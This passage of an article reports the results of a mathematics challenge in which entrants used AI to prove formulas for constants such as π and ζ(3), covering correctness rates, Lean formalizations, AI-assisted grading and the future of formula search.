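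The challenge attracted 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of written proofs and more than a million lines of code. Sorani and colleagues set aside those that didn't clearly address a problem and those that the same person had later replaced. That left 137 solutions to the eight questions and 31 to the two conjectures. Reviewers judged the written proof and the code separately:

| Question | Solutions | Correct written proofs | Correct code |
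|---|---|---|---|
| Continued fraction for π | 23 | 11 | 7 |
| Recurrence for Euler's constant | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| Recurrence for π + e | 19 | 10 | 5 |
| Sum with harmonic numbers | 19 | 4 | 1 |
| Matrix product for Catalan's constant | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Series for ζ(2) + ζ(3) | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Recurrence for ζ(2) + ζ(3) | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Matrix product for √10005/π | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 137 | 54 | 25 |

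Every problem received at least two correct written proofs, although at the start the leading models had solved none of them from a single prompt. Some of the successful entrants were amateurs. One, with no higher mathematical education, found a solution simpler than the organizers' own.

Entrants also proved one of the open conjectures, the knot-polynomial integral. One entry contained a complete proof in Lean, and several others contained written proofs that are probably correct. The remaining conjecture concerns the numerators and denominators in Apéry's proof that ζ(3) is irrational. It states that, once multiplied by the cubed least common multiple from that proof, they share no exponentially growing factor. If so, the δ of about 0.08 from his argument is the true value for his sequence. Entrants sent only partial results on this conjecture, and it is still open.

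The results are better evidence of what people can do with AI than of what AI can do alone. Entrants chose their own problems and tools, and nobody recorded how much help the models got. Only 61% of submissions named the AI systems used, though the organizers assume the rest used AI as well. Among the tools that entrants reported, GPT models had the best record for written proofs, but this is weak evidence about the models because the entrants were self-selected.

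The code results are clearer. The rules accepted a derivation in computer algebra software as sufficient, but the reviewers found no complete one. All the code they judged correct included a Lean formalization. Lean code can still have gaps, because an author can write "sorry" in place of a proof, which Lean accepts with a warning, or declare a statement as an axiom. None of the code with such gaps passed, compared with 58% of the code in other entries that used Lean. The paper's account of the winners is not quite consistent. It credits the first correct solutions to five questions with correct Lean proofs, but its table shows no correct code for two of those questions.

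Grading the submissions was itself a research problem. A single reviewer assessed each part of a submission, often with help from a language model. The organizers also tested whether models could grade without people. Three models agreed with the human verdict on 54.2% of the code, exactly the score a grader would have gotten by marking everything "partial".

The organizers then built a pipeline that runs the code, has a model summarize the code and the written proof separately, and compares the two summaries before the grader decides. Agreement on code rose to 63.3%. On written proofs, the pipeline mainly made the graders stricter. They wrongly passed fewer proofs, but they marked down 35.8% of correct proofs, up from 28.4%.

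### What is left for formula search

A new continued fraction for π is worth much less now than in 2019. The Ramanujan Machine Group itself says that AI can immediately prove most simple formulas, and a proof often shows that the formula is a special case of an older result. Running a proof system on the group's whole list of unproved formulas would probably settle much of the dispute over novelty by showing which ones follow from a known theorem in a few lines.

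Choosing what to prove is harder to automate than proving it, or at least harder to measure. First Proof tested only proofs because its organizers had no concrete proposal for measuring whether an AI system can come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions. A formula search can't judge what is interesting either, but it does produce precise statements that anyone can check to thousands of digits before spending money on a proof. Sorani and colleagues see open conjectures of this kind as a renewable supply of test problems, which they will need because eight of their ten problems were solved in a month and a ninth was proved too.

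Searches for a better δ are also still useful. The determinant method proved that ζ(5) is irrational, but it only bounds the irrationality measure at 171, and a matrix field with a positive δ might give a much lower bound. Finding one is an optimization problem, and general models can help by writing the search code.

The unidentified limits from the degree-5 search, such as 1.20426…, may be the most interesting unresolved results. Nobody can use a proof system on them until a person or program identifies the numbers.
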